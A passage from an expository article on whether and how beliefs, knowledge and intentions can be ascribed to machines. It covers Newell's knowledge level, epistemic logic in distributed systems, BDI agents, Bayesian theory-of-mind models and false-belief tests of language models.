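The critic can also argue that we may need an explanation that is false. For centuries, astronomers predicted the planets' positions using a model of circles moving on circles, though the planets don't move that way. McCarthy's six reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs all come from limits on what people can find out, so they may be better evidence about people than about the programs. List's test partly meets this objection, because what would happen if the balance were different doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Finally, someone who agrees with Searle can accept that a state causes the refusal but deny that the state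 is about money.

The argument gives little support to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, because we can explain what thermostats do without mentioning beliefs. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still agree with Searle that a thermostat has none.

### Belief without consciousness

A state is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state of affairs to be achieved. Neither definition mentions consciousness or feeling, and neither do McCarthy's criteria or Dennett's account of an intentional system. A customer who says that the cash machine thinks he has £40 isn't implying that it feels anything.

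Human beliefs give some support to separating belief from consciousness. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, though she isn't conscious of anything. But she can wake up and think about Paris. Searle wrote in 1979 that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, though he admitted he didn't know how to demonstrate this. Anyone who accepts his view has to decide whether a machine could be conscious before ascribing any literal belief to it.

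Some objections to machine minds concern only feeling, such as Searle's demand that beliefs could be nervous or anxious. Another is Block's earlier thought experiment, in which the people of China, connected by radio, do the work of the nerve cells in a brain that controls an artificial body. It seems doubtful that this system would feel pain, but that isn't a reason to deny that it believes it is raining if it has registered the rain and put up an umbrella.

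The Chinese room concerns both consciousness and belief. When Searle says he understands no Chinese in the room, he is reporting what he is aware of, which is good evidence that he has no conscious understanding of it. But his claim that the symbols mean nothing to the system would, if true, rule out unconscious beliefs as well. The argument from derived intentionality and Block's table also concern belief or intelligence, not feeling, so we can't answer them by saying a machine may have beliefs without being conscious.

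## How have programs been designed around beliefs and knowledge?

Engineers can use words like "know" and "believe" in designing programs without settling whether the words are literally true of machines, as long as the words have a definite meaning and help them find out whether a design will work.

### The knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Allen Newell (1980) treated knowledge as an engineering concept. He proposed that computer systems have a knowledge level above the levels of circuits, logic gates and programs. At this level, an agent has only a body of knowledge, some goals and a set of actions it can take. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behavior: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

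Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle that an agent chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. Knowledge so defined is not itself stored in the machine's memory. A trip planner may store a list of flights, but the list gives it knowledge only together with routines that search the list and draw conclusions from it. Newell summarised this as "representation equals knowledge plus access".

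Newell drew the idea from the way his colleagues already talked. When programmers say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that its present routines, working on its present data, would never find the right move however long they ran. Somebody has to give the program more information. If the program already has the information but runs out of time, the programmers should work on its search. Newell used the same distinction to classify research. The medical program MYCIN was mainly a contribution to knowledge, because it captured what specialists know and reasoned with it by a familiar method. Hans Berliner's improvement to his backgammon program was a contribution to processing, because it corrected the way the program combined its scores for a position and added nothing to what people knew about backgammon.

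The principle of rationality often leaves the choice of action open. Suppose a trip planner has to get a customer to Boston by six o'clock, and knows that the ten o'clock flight and the noon flight would both do it. Newell's rule for such cases is that it selects both. If the customer also wants to spend less than £100, and only the noon flight and the night train are that cheap, a further rule tells us to take the actions that serve both goals:

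{ten o'clock flight, noon flight} ∩ {noon flight, night train} = {noon flight}

If the noon flight is full, no action serves both goals, and these rules don't tell us what the planner will do. We could add preferences between goals, or calculations of risk, but Newell thought that no extension would cover every case. He gave the example of Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess can send her lover through one door to a tiger or through the other to a rival, whom he will marry. Even if we knew everything she knows and wants, we couldn't predict which door she will choose. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" for this reason.

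Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he read Dennett as treating the knowledge level as dependent on the observer. Newell held that the level exists in the same way as the circuit level, and offered this as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out wrong. He acknowledged, however, that the knowledge level lacks four features that the other levels share. It has little internal structure, no parts whose local workings add up to the behaviour, and no identifiable physical medium, and it does not predict behaviour completely. An engineer can use the distinction between missing knowledge and poor processing without accepting that knowledge forms a level of the same kind as the others.

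### Knowledge in networks of computers

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together by sending messages, like a bank's central computer and its cash machines. Each computer can act only on the information it has, so designers naturally talk about what each one knows. They might say that a sender can discard a message once it knows that the message has arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave such talk an exact meaning. They had noticed that it disappeared from the formal proofs that a system works, and that the proofs were hard to follow without it.

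A run is a complete history of one way the system could behave. At each time t in a run r, each process (a program running on one of the computers) has a local state, which consists of the information it can use in deciding what to do. Process i knows a fact φ if φ is true at every point, in every possible run, at which i has the same local state as it has now:

Kᵢφ is true at (r,t) if and only if φ is true at every (r′,t′) where i's local state is the same as at (r,t)

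Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this definition "completely external". The designer considers other possible runs and ascribes the knowledge to the process, which may be running a ten-line program that does not analyze those runs.

What a process knows depends on which runs are possible, and therefore on what the other processes are programmed to do. In Moses's example, four computers in a line each hold a number, and the computer at one end has to print the largest. This computer holds 75 and receives 100 from its neighbour. If the computers report only their own numbers, the third might hold 150, so the first doesn't know that 100 is the largest. If each computer instead waits for a number from the one beyond it and passes on the larger of that number and its own, the first knows from the same message that 100 is the largest.

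A computer can learn even from the absence of a message. Suppose the computers start together, each message takes one tick of the clock, and a computer forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has sent before. If the first computer knows that no other is more than three steps away, and nothing larger than 100 has arrived by the third tick, it knows that 100 is the largest number.

Moses also used the definition to prove a result about cash machines that must pay only customers who have enough money. A machine that never breaks this rule must know that a customer has enough before it pays, even though the rule doesn't mention knowledge. The proof assumes that the machine's local state determines whether it pays. If the machine paid Alice without knowing that she had enough money, then by the definition of knowledge there would be a possible situation in which its local state was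 the same but she had too little. It would pay her there too, and break the rule. So if the machine loses its connection to the bank and can't know whether Alice has enough, it must refuse her, even if she has plenty.

The result applies to any action that depends only on a process's local state, and to any condition that must hold when the process acts. The designer must get the information to the machine and make sure the machine can detect that it has it. The result can also show that a proposed design can't satisfy a rule. If another cash machine might be paying out Alice's money at the same moment, this one can't know that her balance is still sufficient. The bank must either lock her account during each withdrawal or accept that it will sometimes pay out more than she has.

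Knowledge in this sense is always true, because the actual situation is one of those that the process can't rule out. If a bank's system thinks a customer has £40 when he really has £240, we can say that it doesn't know about his deposit. But to describe its mistake, we need a concept of belief, such as McCarthy's, that allows beliefs to be false.

### Sending one bit

The standard example of designing with knowledge appears in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a textbook by Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi. A sender has to communicate one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose any message in either direction. They exchange messages in rounds. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit.

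We can work out from the definition what each process knows at each stage.

| Latest event | Does the receiver know the bit? | Does the sender know that the receiver knows? | Does the receiver know that the sender knows this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line loses the sender's message | No | No | No |
| The bit arrives | Yes | No | No |
| An acknowledgement arrives | Yes | Yes | No |

Before the bit arrives, the receiver's local state is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. After it arrives, the sender's state is the same as if the line had lost the message. Once the sender gets an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit, because the receiver sends an acknowledgement only after receiving the bit. But the receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived.

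The sender's program can refer to acknowledgements directly: if one has arrived, do nothing, and otherwise send the bit. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, compare this with a program that refers to knowledge:

if K_S K_R(bit) then do nothing, else send the bit

Here K_R(bit) means that the receiver knows whether the bit is 0 or 1. This version states the purpose of sending and leaves open how the sender finds out that it has succeeded. On the unreliable line, the sender finds out from an acknowledgement. If every message were certain to arrive in the round it was sent, the sender would know after one round that it had succeeded, without an acknowledgement. If every message took exactly five rounds, the program that waits for an acknowledgement would send the bit ten times, while the one that tests for knowledge would stop after five.

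The receiver can follow a program of this kind too. In *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2009), it keeps sending its acknowledgement until it knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. But if the line can lose any message, the receiver can't be certain from the sender's silence that an acknowledgement arrived, so it will go on acknowledging for ever unless the sender sends it another message.

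Tests for knowledge can also go wrong in ways that ordinary programs can't. Sending five copies seems wasteful if the first is sure to arrive, so a designer might tell the sender to stop as soon as it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit. No program can carry out this instruction. If the sender sends the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so under the instruction it must not send it. If it never sends the bit, it knows that the bit will never arrive, so it must send it. Halpern and Moses admit that the instruction stayed in a draft of the 1995 textbook for several months before they and their co-authors saw the problem.

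*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) therefore treats such programs as specifications, which a designer must show to be consistent before looking for an ordinary program that meets them. Halpern and Moses repaired the instruction with a counterfactual: the sender should stop if it believes that the receiver would eventually get the bit even if the sender did nothing now. With this change, the sender sends the bit exactly once. Evaluating the counterfactual means considering runs in which the sender departs from its own program, so Halpern and Moses have it believe, not know, that the processes follow their programs. They used Lewis's account of counterfactuals, but found no guidance in the philosophical literature on which runs count as most like the actual one, so they had to decide this themselves.

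The receiver's remaining uncertainty doesn't matter when the only aim is to deliver a bit, but it makes some other tasks impossible. In a well-known puzzle, two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Suppose a safe attack is possible after some number of delivered messages, and let n be the smallest such number. It can't be zero, since the second general would then know nothing of the plan. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other must attack whether it arrives or not. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of n as the smallest number, so no number of messages is enough.

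Halpern and Moses explained this result in terms of common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge, and each delivered message adds at most one level. The same argument applies to two computers that must change their copies of a record at exactly the same moment. Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't attain common knowledge, and defined weaker forms that are enough when the computers may act within some fixed time of each other.

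### Processes that know too much

Under this definition, a process knows every logical truth, and if it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it also knows ψ. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience, and it can make the definition useless. Suppose a bank protects its messages with a code that anyone could break by finding the two prime factors of a published 600-digit number. An intruder's computer stores the number. The number's factors are the same in every situation where the computer stores it, so by the definition the computer already knows them. But the code protects the messages only because the intruder can't work out the factors in time.

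Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four repairs:

- We can simply list the sentences that the agent knows, and leave the factors off the list.
- We can require the agent to be aware of a sentence as well as having information from which it follows.
- We can say that the agent knows a sentence if its own algorithm answers "yes" when asked about it. The algorithm may also answer "no" or "?".
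- We can let the agent consider impossible worlds, including one in which the published number has different factors.

In the simplest setting, all four repairs can describe an agent that knows any finite set of sentences. But if any set is allowed, we have no general law for working out what else an agent knows, so we can't predict that someone who knows two premises will draw even an obvious conclusion. Halpern and Pucella also show that the repairs stop being equivalent if an agent must regard at least one world as possible, as it must when we assign probabilities. They conclude that the choice depends on the application. For the intruder, the repair that refers to an algorithm seems best, because it makes knowledge depend on what his computer can calculate, which is what the bank needs to know.

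Some engineers can ignore the problem. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, observed that processes in distributed systems usually know such simple things that the effort of reasoning doesn't matter, though he too made an exception for codes based on number theory. Newell accepted that an agent at the knowledge level knows everything that follows from what it knows, and called this an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic will add up a column of figures, but badly for predicting what a person will conclude after a few minutes with unfamiliar axioms. For cases like the second, he relied on the program level to describe how the agent searches for conclusions. One would also look there to explain the case of Stich's safety engineer, whose data implied a warning that nobody could yet have derived. McCarthy avoided the problem by requiring only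 that a machine believe the sufficiently obvious consequences of its beliefs.

### Belief, desire and intention

An agent with limited time has to decide when to stop deliberating as well as what to conclude. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people manage this by forming intentions, which beliefs and desires alone can't replace. Someone who intends to catch the ten o'clock flight no longer weighs it against the noon flight. She works out how to get to the airport, and turns down a meeting at half past ten without comparing it with the trip.

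Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built on this idea in the 1990s, in both logic and working software. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program repeatedly updates its beliefs with new information, generates options that would serve its goals, commits to one as an intention, and carries out the next step. It drops an intention when it has achieved it or comes to believe that it can't. Here is how a BDI trip planner might get a customer to Boston by six o'clock.

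| Cycle | New beliefs | Options considered | Intention | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both the ten o'clock and the noon flight have seats | Either flight | Use the ten o'clock flight | Buy a ticket for it |
| 2 | The noon flight is now £5 cheaper | None | Use the ten o'clock flight | Send the customer the ticket |
| 3 | The airline has cancelled the ten o'clock flight | The noon flight or a train | Use the noon flight | Buy a ticket for it |

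In the first cycle, Newell's principle would select both flights and give no way to choose between them. The BDI program picks one. In the second cycle it keeps to that choice, because a planner that started again with every price change might spend more on cancellation fees than it saved. In the third it drops the intention but keeps the goal, so it looks for another way to reach Boston.

How firmly a program should hold to its intentions depends on how fast its surroundings change. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 with simulated agents that scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. Bold agents finished one plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered often. The bold agents did better than the cautious ones when the grid changed slowly and worse when it changed fast.

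Rao and Georgeff also made sure that an agent need not intend everything it expects to result from its intentions. Suppose the trip planner believes that a customer who takes the ten o'clock flight will have to get up at six. If it therefore intended him to get up at six, it would have to treat the plan as failing if he slept until seven and still caught the flight. An engineer who keeps beliefs and intentions separate can have the planner revise its belief without changing the plan.

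BDI programs have done practical work. Rao and Georgeff described an air-traffic system for Sydney airport with one agent for each arriving aircraft. The rubble-lifting robot discussed earlier also has a BDI design.

### When is a label justified?

A part of a program labelled "beliefs" or "intentions" may not fit the label, as the miswired heating controller showed. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs flattering names, and Shoham took the complaint seriously. He quoted McCarthy's distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions at length, then set three conditions for calling part of a machine a belief, or any other mental quality. There must be a precise theory of that quality that roughly matches the ordinary use of the word. The designer must show that the part obeys the theory. The theory must also be of real help in analysing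 or designing the machine.

Knowledge in distributed systems meets these conditions. The theory is the logic of K, the processes satisfy it by definition, and engineers have used it to prove properties of their systems. Engineers could in principle replace every statement about knowledge with one about local states, but Shoham thought the statements would become complicated and lose their intuitive meaning.

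A light switch fails the last condition. Shoham said we can coherently treat it as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so whenever it believes we want it to. In this description, we tell the switch what we want by flicking it. The description never leads to a wrong prediction, but we gain nothing from it because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation. McCarthy had refused to ascribe beliefs to light switches for much the same reason in his reply to Searle.

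Moses also discusses a switch, and his definition of knowledge gives a slightly more informative answer. When a bedside lamp's switch is off, the switch "knows" that the lamp is not lit. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is lit only if the bulb has not burnt out in any possible run. An engineer can see from this that the switch's position alone doesn't show whether the lamp is working. But the same definition ascribes knowledge very freely. A stone whose local state never changes would know every fact that is true at all times in all possible runs. McCarthy's preference for economy rules out ascribing knowledge to the stone, and Moses notes that we usually ascribe knowledge to things that can act.

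Shoham wanted to build programs out of mental qualities, not only analyse them in those terms. In ordinary object-oriented programming, a program consists of modules that exchange messages, and the programmer may put anything into a module's state and messages. In his agent-oriented programming, a module's state consists of components such as beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and its messages are of fixed types, such as informing, requesting, offering and promising. One of his examples is a welding robot called Calvin, which has promised to weld ten car bodies for one employee. When another employee asks it to weld four more the same day, Calvin refuses because this would conflict with its promise. It changes its plans only when the program in charge of the plant orders it to. Both employees can understand the refusal, and can see whom to ask for a different decision, without knowing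 how Calvin schedules its work.

### Checking what a program believes

Shoham's constraints on agents include honesty. A programmer can build honesty into her own agents, but in the 1990s several groups were developing standard languages that would let programs from different companies communicate. The standard published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents defined messages by the sender's mental state. Roughly, a program that informs another of something must believe it, must intend the other to believe it, and must not think the other already has an opinion on the matter.

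Munindar Singh objected in "Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles" (1998) that nobody outside a program can check whether it meets a standard that requires it to believe what it tells other programs. Suppose an airline's program tells a trip planner that a flight has seats, but the flight is full. The airline breached the standard if its program believed the flight was full, but not if the program mistakenly believed there were seats. The planner's owner can't tell which happened, because he sees only the message. The airline won't show him its code, and the code may contain nothing that even the airline's engineers would call a belief.

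Singh was criticizing a tradition that drew philosophical support from McCarthy's 1979 paper, but his objection doesn't affect most of that paper. The airline's engineers could still inspect their program, find the false belief and correct it. The difficulty arises when two parties need a rule that both can enforce. They might disagree even with access to the code, because McCarthy expected his criteria for a good belief predicate to remain somewhat vague.

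Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A program that promises to deliver something by Friday is committed to the recipient, and anyone with a record of the messages and the delivery can tell whether it met the commitment. One of Shoham's own examples, adapted from McCarthy, already works this way. An airline that confirms a reservation commits itself to giving the passenger a boarding pass on the day, and the passenger can tell at the airport whether it has done so, whatever the airline's program believes. This standard treats mistaken and lying programs alike. If informing someone of a fact means being answerable for its truth, the airline is in breach as soon as the flight turns out to be full, and the customer needs to know what the program believed only to decide whether to trust it next time.

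## How can one machine work out what another believes?

A trip-planning program, like its owner, can't look inside an airline's program to find out what that program believes. Designers who know every program in a system can work out what each one knows, but other companies wrote most of the programs a trip planner deals with. McCarthy thought a machine in this position needs to ascribe beliefs for the same reason people do, which is that beliefs express much of what one intelligence can find out about another.

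In 1979 McCarthy wrote that a program must ascribe knowledge, beliefs and wants to people and other machines to get information and cooperation from them. A trip planner, for example, has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and to airlines' reservation computers. Suppose one airline's computer stores the number of seats sold on each flight, and another's a list of empty seats. The planner can ignore the difference and assume that both know whether the noon flight has an empty seat. He expected that as a program got better at interpreting what others told it, it would need to know less about how they stored their information, and its ascriptions would look more like the ones people make about each other.

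One of McCarthy's examples was the complaint that a machine knows I want a reservation to Boston and can give me one, but won't. A trip-planning program could use each part of this complaint. If the reservation computer doesn't know what the planner wants, the planner should rephrase its request. If the computer can't provide a seat because the flight is full, the planner should try another flight. If the computer is holding back the last seats for people who pay more, the planner could offer a higher fare.

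### Robots in the Game of Life

McCarthy argued that machines would need to ascribe beliefs even if they knew the physics of their world completely. He imagined robots living in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells can form computers that run any program and build copies of themselves. McCarthy's robots are computers of this kind, programmed to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals together or in competition.

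A Life robot can know the rules exactly. If the world started with a finite pattern, the robot can also know that pattern by reading a description of it stored on a strip of cells. The strip is part of the starting pattern, so it seems to need its own description, and so on forever. McCarthy solved this by letting the robots read the same strip both as a description of the world and as a description of the strip.

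With this information, a robot can work out the history of its world tick by tick, if it has room to grow more memory. But it needs many ticks to simulate one, so its simulation never catches up with the present.

Better mathematics would help predict some patterns, such as a glider, which is a small group of cells that travels across the grid. But no method can predict the future of every pattern before it happens. If one could, a robot could use it to find out whether it was about to turn left or right and then do the opposite, which would make the prediction false.

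The rules of Life also don't determine how other robots work. Large blocks of Life cells can imitate the cells of any other such grid world, whatever its rules, so there are infinitely many ways to build a robot. To learn how its neighbours work, a robot needs either information about the starting pattern or experiments on the neighbours themselves, which McCarthy called experimental "biology". He thought people were in a similar position, because the laws of physics and chemistry allow many biologies, and nerve cells can form any mental structure.

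McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would need programs that ascribe purposes and beliefs to the other robots and predict that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. Its designer could build these programs in, or the robot could develop them from experience. McCarthy thought the example suggested that much of the structure of the human mind is not an accident of evolution, because any good problem solver would need it.

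He made this claim "without any idea of how to give a mathematical proof", and it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They show that a robot can't predict everything by simulating cells, but the robot could take other shortcuts. If it had a copy of its neighbour's program and memory, it could run the program, which takes far less work than simulating every cell in the neighbour's body. It could also rely on the neighbour's habits, and expect one that has always gone to a certain place to go there again.

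Both shortcuts often fail. A robot will rarely know what is in another robot's memory, just as the engineer outside the bank doesn't know what is in its computer. Habits are a poor guide when circumstances change. Suppose a warehouse robot has always collected its parcels from dock A, but today's parcel is at dock B. An observer that relies on habit will expect the robot at dock A, but one that keeps track of what the robot has seen can predict that the robot will go to B if it saw the parcel arrive there. This is a good reason to expect Life robots to find belief ascription useful, but it doesn't show that they need it.

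### From an action back to a belief

To work out what the warehouse robot believes from where it goes, an observer can use Bayes' rule:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The left side is the probability that the robot has a certain belief and goal, given its action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that a robot with that belief and goal would take that action. The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave to that belief and goal before seeing the action.

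Suppose the observer sees the robot go to dock A while its parcel is at dock B. Beforehand, the observer thought there was a 0.2 chance that the robot believed the parcel was at A, and a 0.8 chance that it believed the parcel was at B. The observer also thought there was a 0.9 chance that the robot wanted the parcel, whatever it believed. A robot that wants the parcel goes to A with probability 0.9 if it believes the parcel is there, and 0.05 if it believes the parcel is at B. A robot that doesn't want the parcel goes to A half the time.

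| Where the robot believes the parcel is | Does it want the parcel? | Prior | Chance of going to A | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock A | Yes | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 65% |
| Dock B | Yes | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 15% |
| Dock A | No | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 4% |
| Dock B | No | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 16% |

The products add up to 0.248, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that the robot believes the parcel is at A has risen from 20% to about 69%. The probability that it wants the parcel has fallen from 90% to 80%, because a robot that didn't want the parcel might also have gone to A.

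The observer's conclusions about the belief and the goal now depend on each other. If the observer learns that the robot wants the parcel, the probability that the robot holds the false belief rises to 82%. That probability returns to 20% if the observer learns that the robot doesn't want the parcel, because in that case the robot's choice of dock had nothing to do with it.

The prior of 0.2 fits Dennett's rule that we should expect a system to believe the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. An observer that knew the robot was recharging when someone moved the parcel from A to B would start with a much higher prior, say 0.9, and end up about 99% sure that the robot believed the parcel was at A.

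The calculation also assumes that the robot is fairly rational. If it were equally likely to go to A whatever it believed, its action would provide no evidence about its beliefs. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) cites Dennett for the assumption that rational agents behave optimally, which lets an observer choose among the infinitely many possible explanations of an action. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the observer can't infer such an assumption from the robot's behaviour alone. But the assumption can be weaker than Dennett's. The 0.05 in the example allows for a robot that sometimes goes to the wrong dock by mistake.

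### The student and the food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about beliefs and desires match this kind of calculation. In one animation, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. Campus has only two parking spaces for trucks. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

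Sixteen participants watched 73 scenes of this kind. They rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the hidden space contained the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers compared the average ratings with those from a program that used Bayes' rule. They designed it on the assumption that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs rationally, and usually takes an efficient route to the food he wants. The correlation between the program's ratings and the participants' was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

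A version of the program in which the student always knows where the trucks are predicted participants' desire ratings less well than the full program (a correlation of 0.72), and its predictions had almost no correlation with their belief ratings (−0.02). But a much simpler rule predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full program (0.77). The rule was based only on which way the student moved, with ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings. It did worse on desires (0.62), and Baker and colleagues noted that most of its predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within each. Still, the belief ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about what the student sees and wants.

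A second experiment, with 176 participants, provides better evidence. They watched someone look for lunch and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. They knew how he ranked the carts and that either of his top two might be closed. Suppose he looks at the cart to the north, goes to look at the one to the west, then returns north and eats there. The northern cart must be his second choice, and his favourite must be to the west but closed. The full program's correlation with people's answers was again 0.91, while the rule based on movement reached only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights.

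These experiments show that the program ascribes much the same beliefs as people do. They can't show that the program or the people are right, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, so we can't learn from the first experiment how people explain mistakes like the one Stich's boy made at the lemonade stand.

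A machine that used this method outside the laboratory would have to consider many more possibilities than three answers about a parking space. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that calculating the best plan for an agent with incomplete information is intractable in general, though good approximations sometimes exist. They also wrote their model of the student by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes a model for each question and adjusts it as needed.

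### An observer that learns from examples

An observer could also learn to predict other machines without a hand-written model of how they think. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to do this. The network predicted what a simulated agent would do next from what the agent had done in earlier mazes and in the current one.

In their test of false beliefs, each agent had to reach a star before collecting its favourite object. It could see only two squares in each direction. When it reached the star, the other objects sometimes swapped places. If this happened out of its sight, the agent still headed for where it had last seen its favourite. The observer could see the whole maze, so to predict this, it had to distinguish what it could see from what the agent could see.

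The observer learned to predict that agents would react to nearby swaps and much less to distant ones. It did not learn exactly where an agent's vision ended, and it overestimated the effect of swaps out of sight. When the agents differed in how far they could see, it inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour. It showed the same pattern even if it had never seen a swap during training.

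Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained the agents to report where they thought the objects were, and trained the observer to predict these reports from the agents' movements. The reports came from the same internal state as the agents' choices but did not affect those choices. The observer correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would more often report false beliefs.

This supports McCarthy's suggestion that a Life robot could develop its theory of other robots from experience. But the observer also learned to predict blind agents, which kept going until they hit a wall and then turned, and agents without memory, which explored by following the walls. It didn't need to ascribe beliefs about the maze to either kind. A Life robot among neighbours this simple might do well without the concept of belief.

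### False beliefs in stories

Language models learn about people from text, so researchers usually test them with stories. In the standard false-belief task, which psychologists introduced for children in 1983, someone leaves an object in one place and doesn't see another person move it. The question is where the first person thinks the object is.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two conflicting results. Kosinski (2024) found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, using forty tasks written for the study so that the model couldn't have memorized them. Ullman (2023) showed that small changes to such tasks could mislead an earlier model, GPT-3.5. In one of the original stories, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the woman could see the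 popcorn, the model still attributed the false belief to her. It may have recognized a familiar kind of story and given the usual answer, or it may have failed to work out that she could see through the bag, which would be a mistake about perception rather than about how beliefs work.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with publicly available weights. In each story, someone moves an object, for example from a box to a basket, and its owner either sees this or doesn't. The story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". The researchers checked whether each model gave "box" or "basket" the higher probability.

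They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying which place the story mentioned first and which last, so a model that always chose the last place mentioned would be right only half the time. Whether the owner had seen the move made a statistically reliable difference in 14 of the 41 models. People chose the right place 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average model. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

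Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence used "thinks" or "believes" rather than "looks for", perhaps because we often say that someone thinks something when we suspect they are wrong. In a test with only false-belief stories, answers that came from this bias would be scored as correct. Trott and colleagues avoided this problem by including an equal number of stories in which the owner's belief was true.

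The main confound is that all 12 stories have the same plot, so a model could learn to choose the old location whenever someone is absent, without working out what that person believes. Trott and colleagues accepted that their results don't rule this out. They also didn't test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

More recent work has tried to deal with shortcuts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories designed so that a model can't succeed by choosing the latest location, copying an earlier phrase or recognizing a standard plot. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models sometimes wrote that a story was a classic false-belief test, which suggests they recognized the puzzle. The study argues that recognition can't fully explain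 their success, because they also improved on other kinds of task.

### Is a chess program a mind-reader?

Psychologists distinguish between having beliefs and being able to ascribe beliefs to others, and many researchers look for evidence of the second ability in animals. The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects that Dennett's theory makes this distinction almost meaningless. We can set out her objection like this:

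1. The intentional stance is the best way to predict an intentional system.
2. An intentional system that deals with another one needs to predict it, and if it is rational, it will use the best way.
3. Therefore any intentional system that deals with another ascribes beliefs to it.

The conclusion would apply to vervet monkeys and even to chess computers. Andrews thinks we should reject both it and the first premise. She argues that people predict one another in several ways, including what she calls the inductive stance. For example, we might expect a colleague to arrive at nine because she always does, without considering what she believes or wants.

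Dennett could instead reject the second premise. Something can be rational enough for us to predict it from the intentional stance without using that stance itself. For example, the chess computer won't take your knight because your pawn would then take its rook. To explain its choice, we need to ascribe to it a belief about what you will do, but not one about what you believe. McCarthy's preference for economy therefore counts against ascribing the second belief. He also wrote that the machines people had built by 1979 rarely had beliefs about beliefs.

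You could test whether a chess computer has beliefs about what you believe by giving it evidence that you are mistaken. Suppose you are playing from memory and say that your pawn is on e7, when it is really on e6 and guards your knight. A human opponent might take the knight with a rook, expecting you not to notice that your pawn can take the rook. An ordinary chess program would ignore your remark and still choose its move as if you would find the best reply.

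## How well do ascribed beliefs predict what language models do?

McCarthy called an ascription useful if it helps someone understand or predict a machine, but he didn't say how to measure that usefulness. Researchers have since tried to measure it. One method compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, only one of which mentions a goal. Another infers a degree of belief from some of a language model's answers and checks how well it predicts the others.

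### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a definition based on Dennett's physical and intentional stances. To describe a system as a device, we give a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. To describe it as an agent, we give it a goal and assume that it usually does whatever serves the goal best. We then work out how probable the system's actual behaviour would be under each description. If we start with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

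P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

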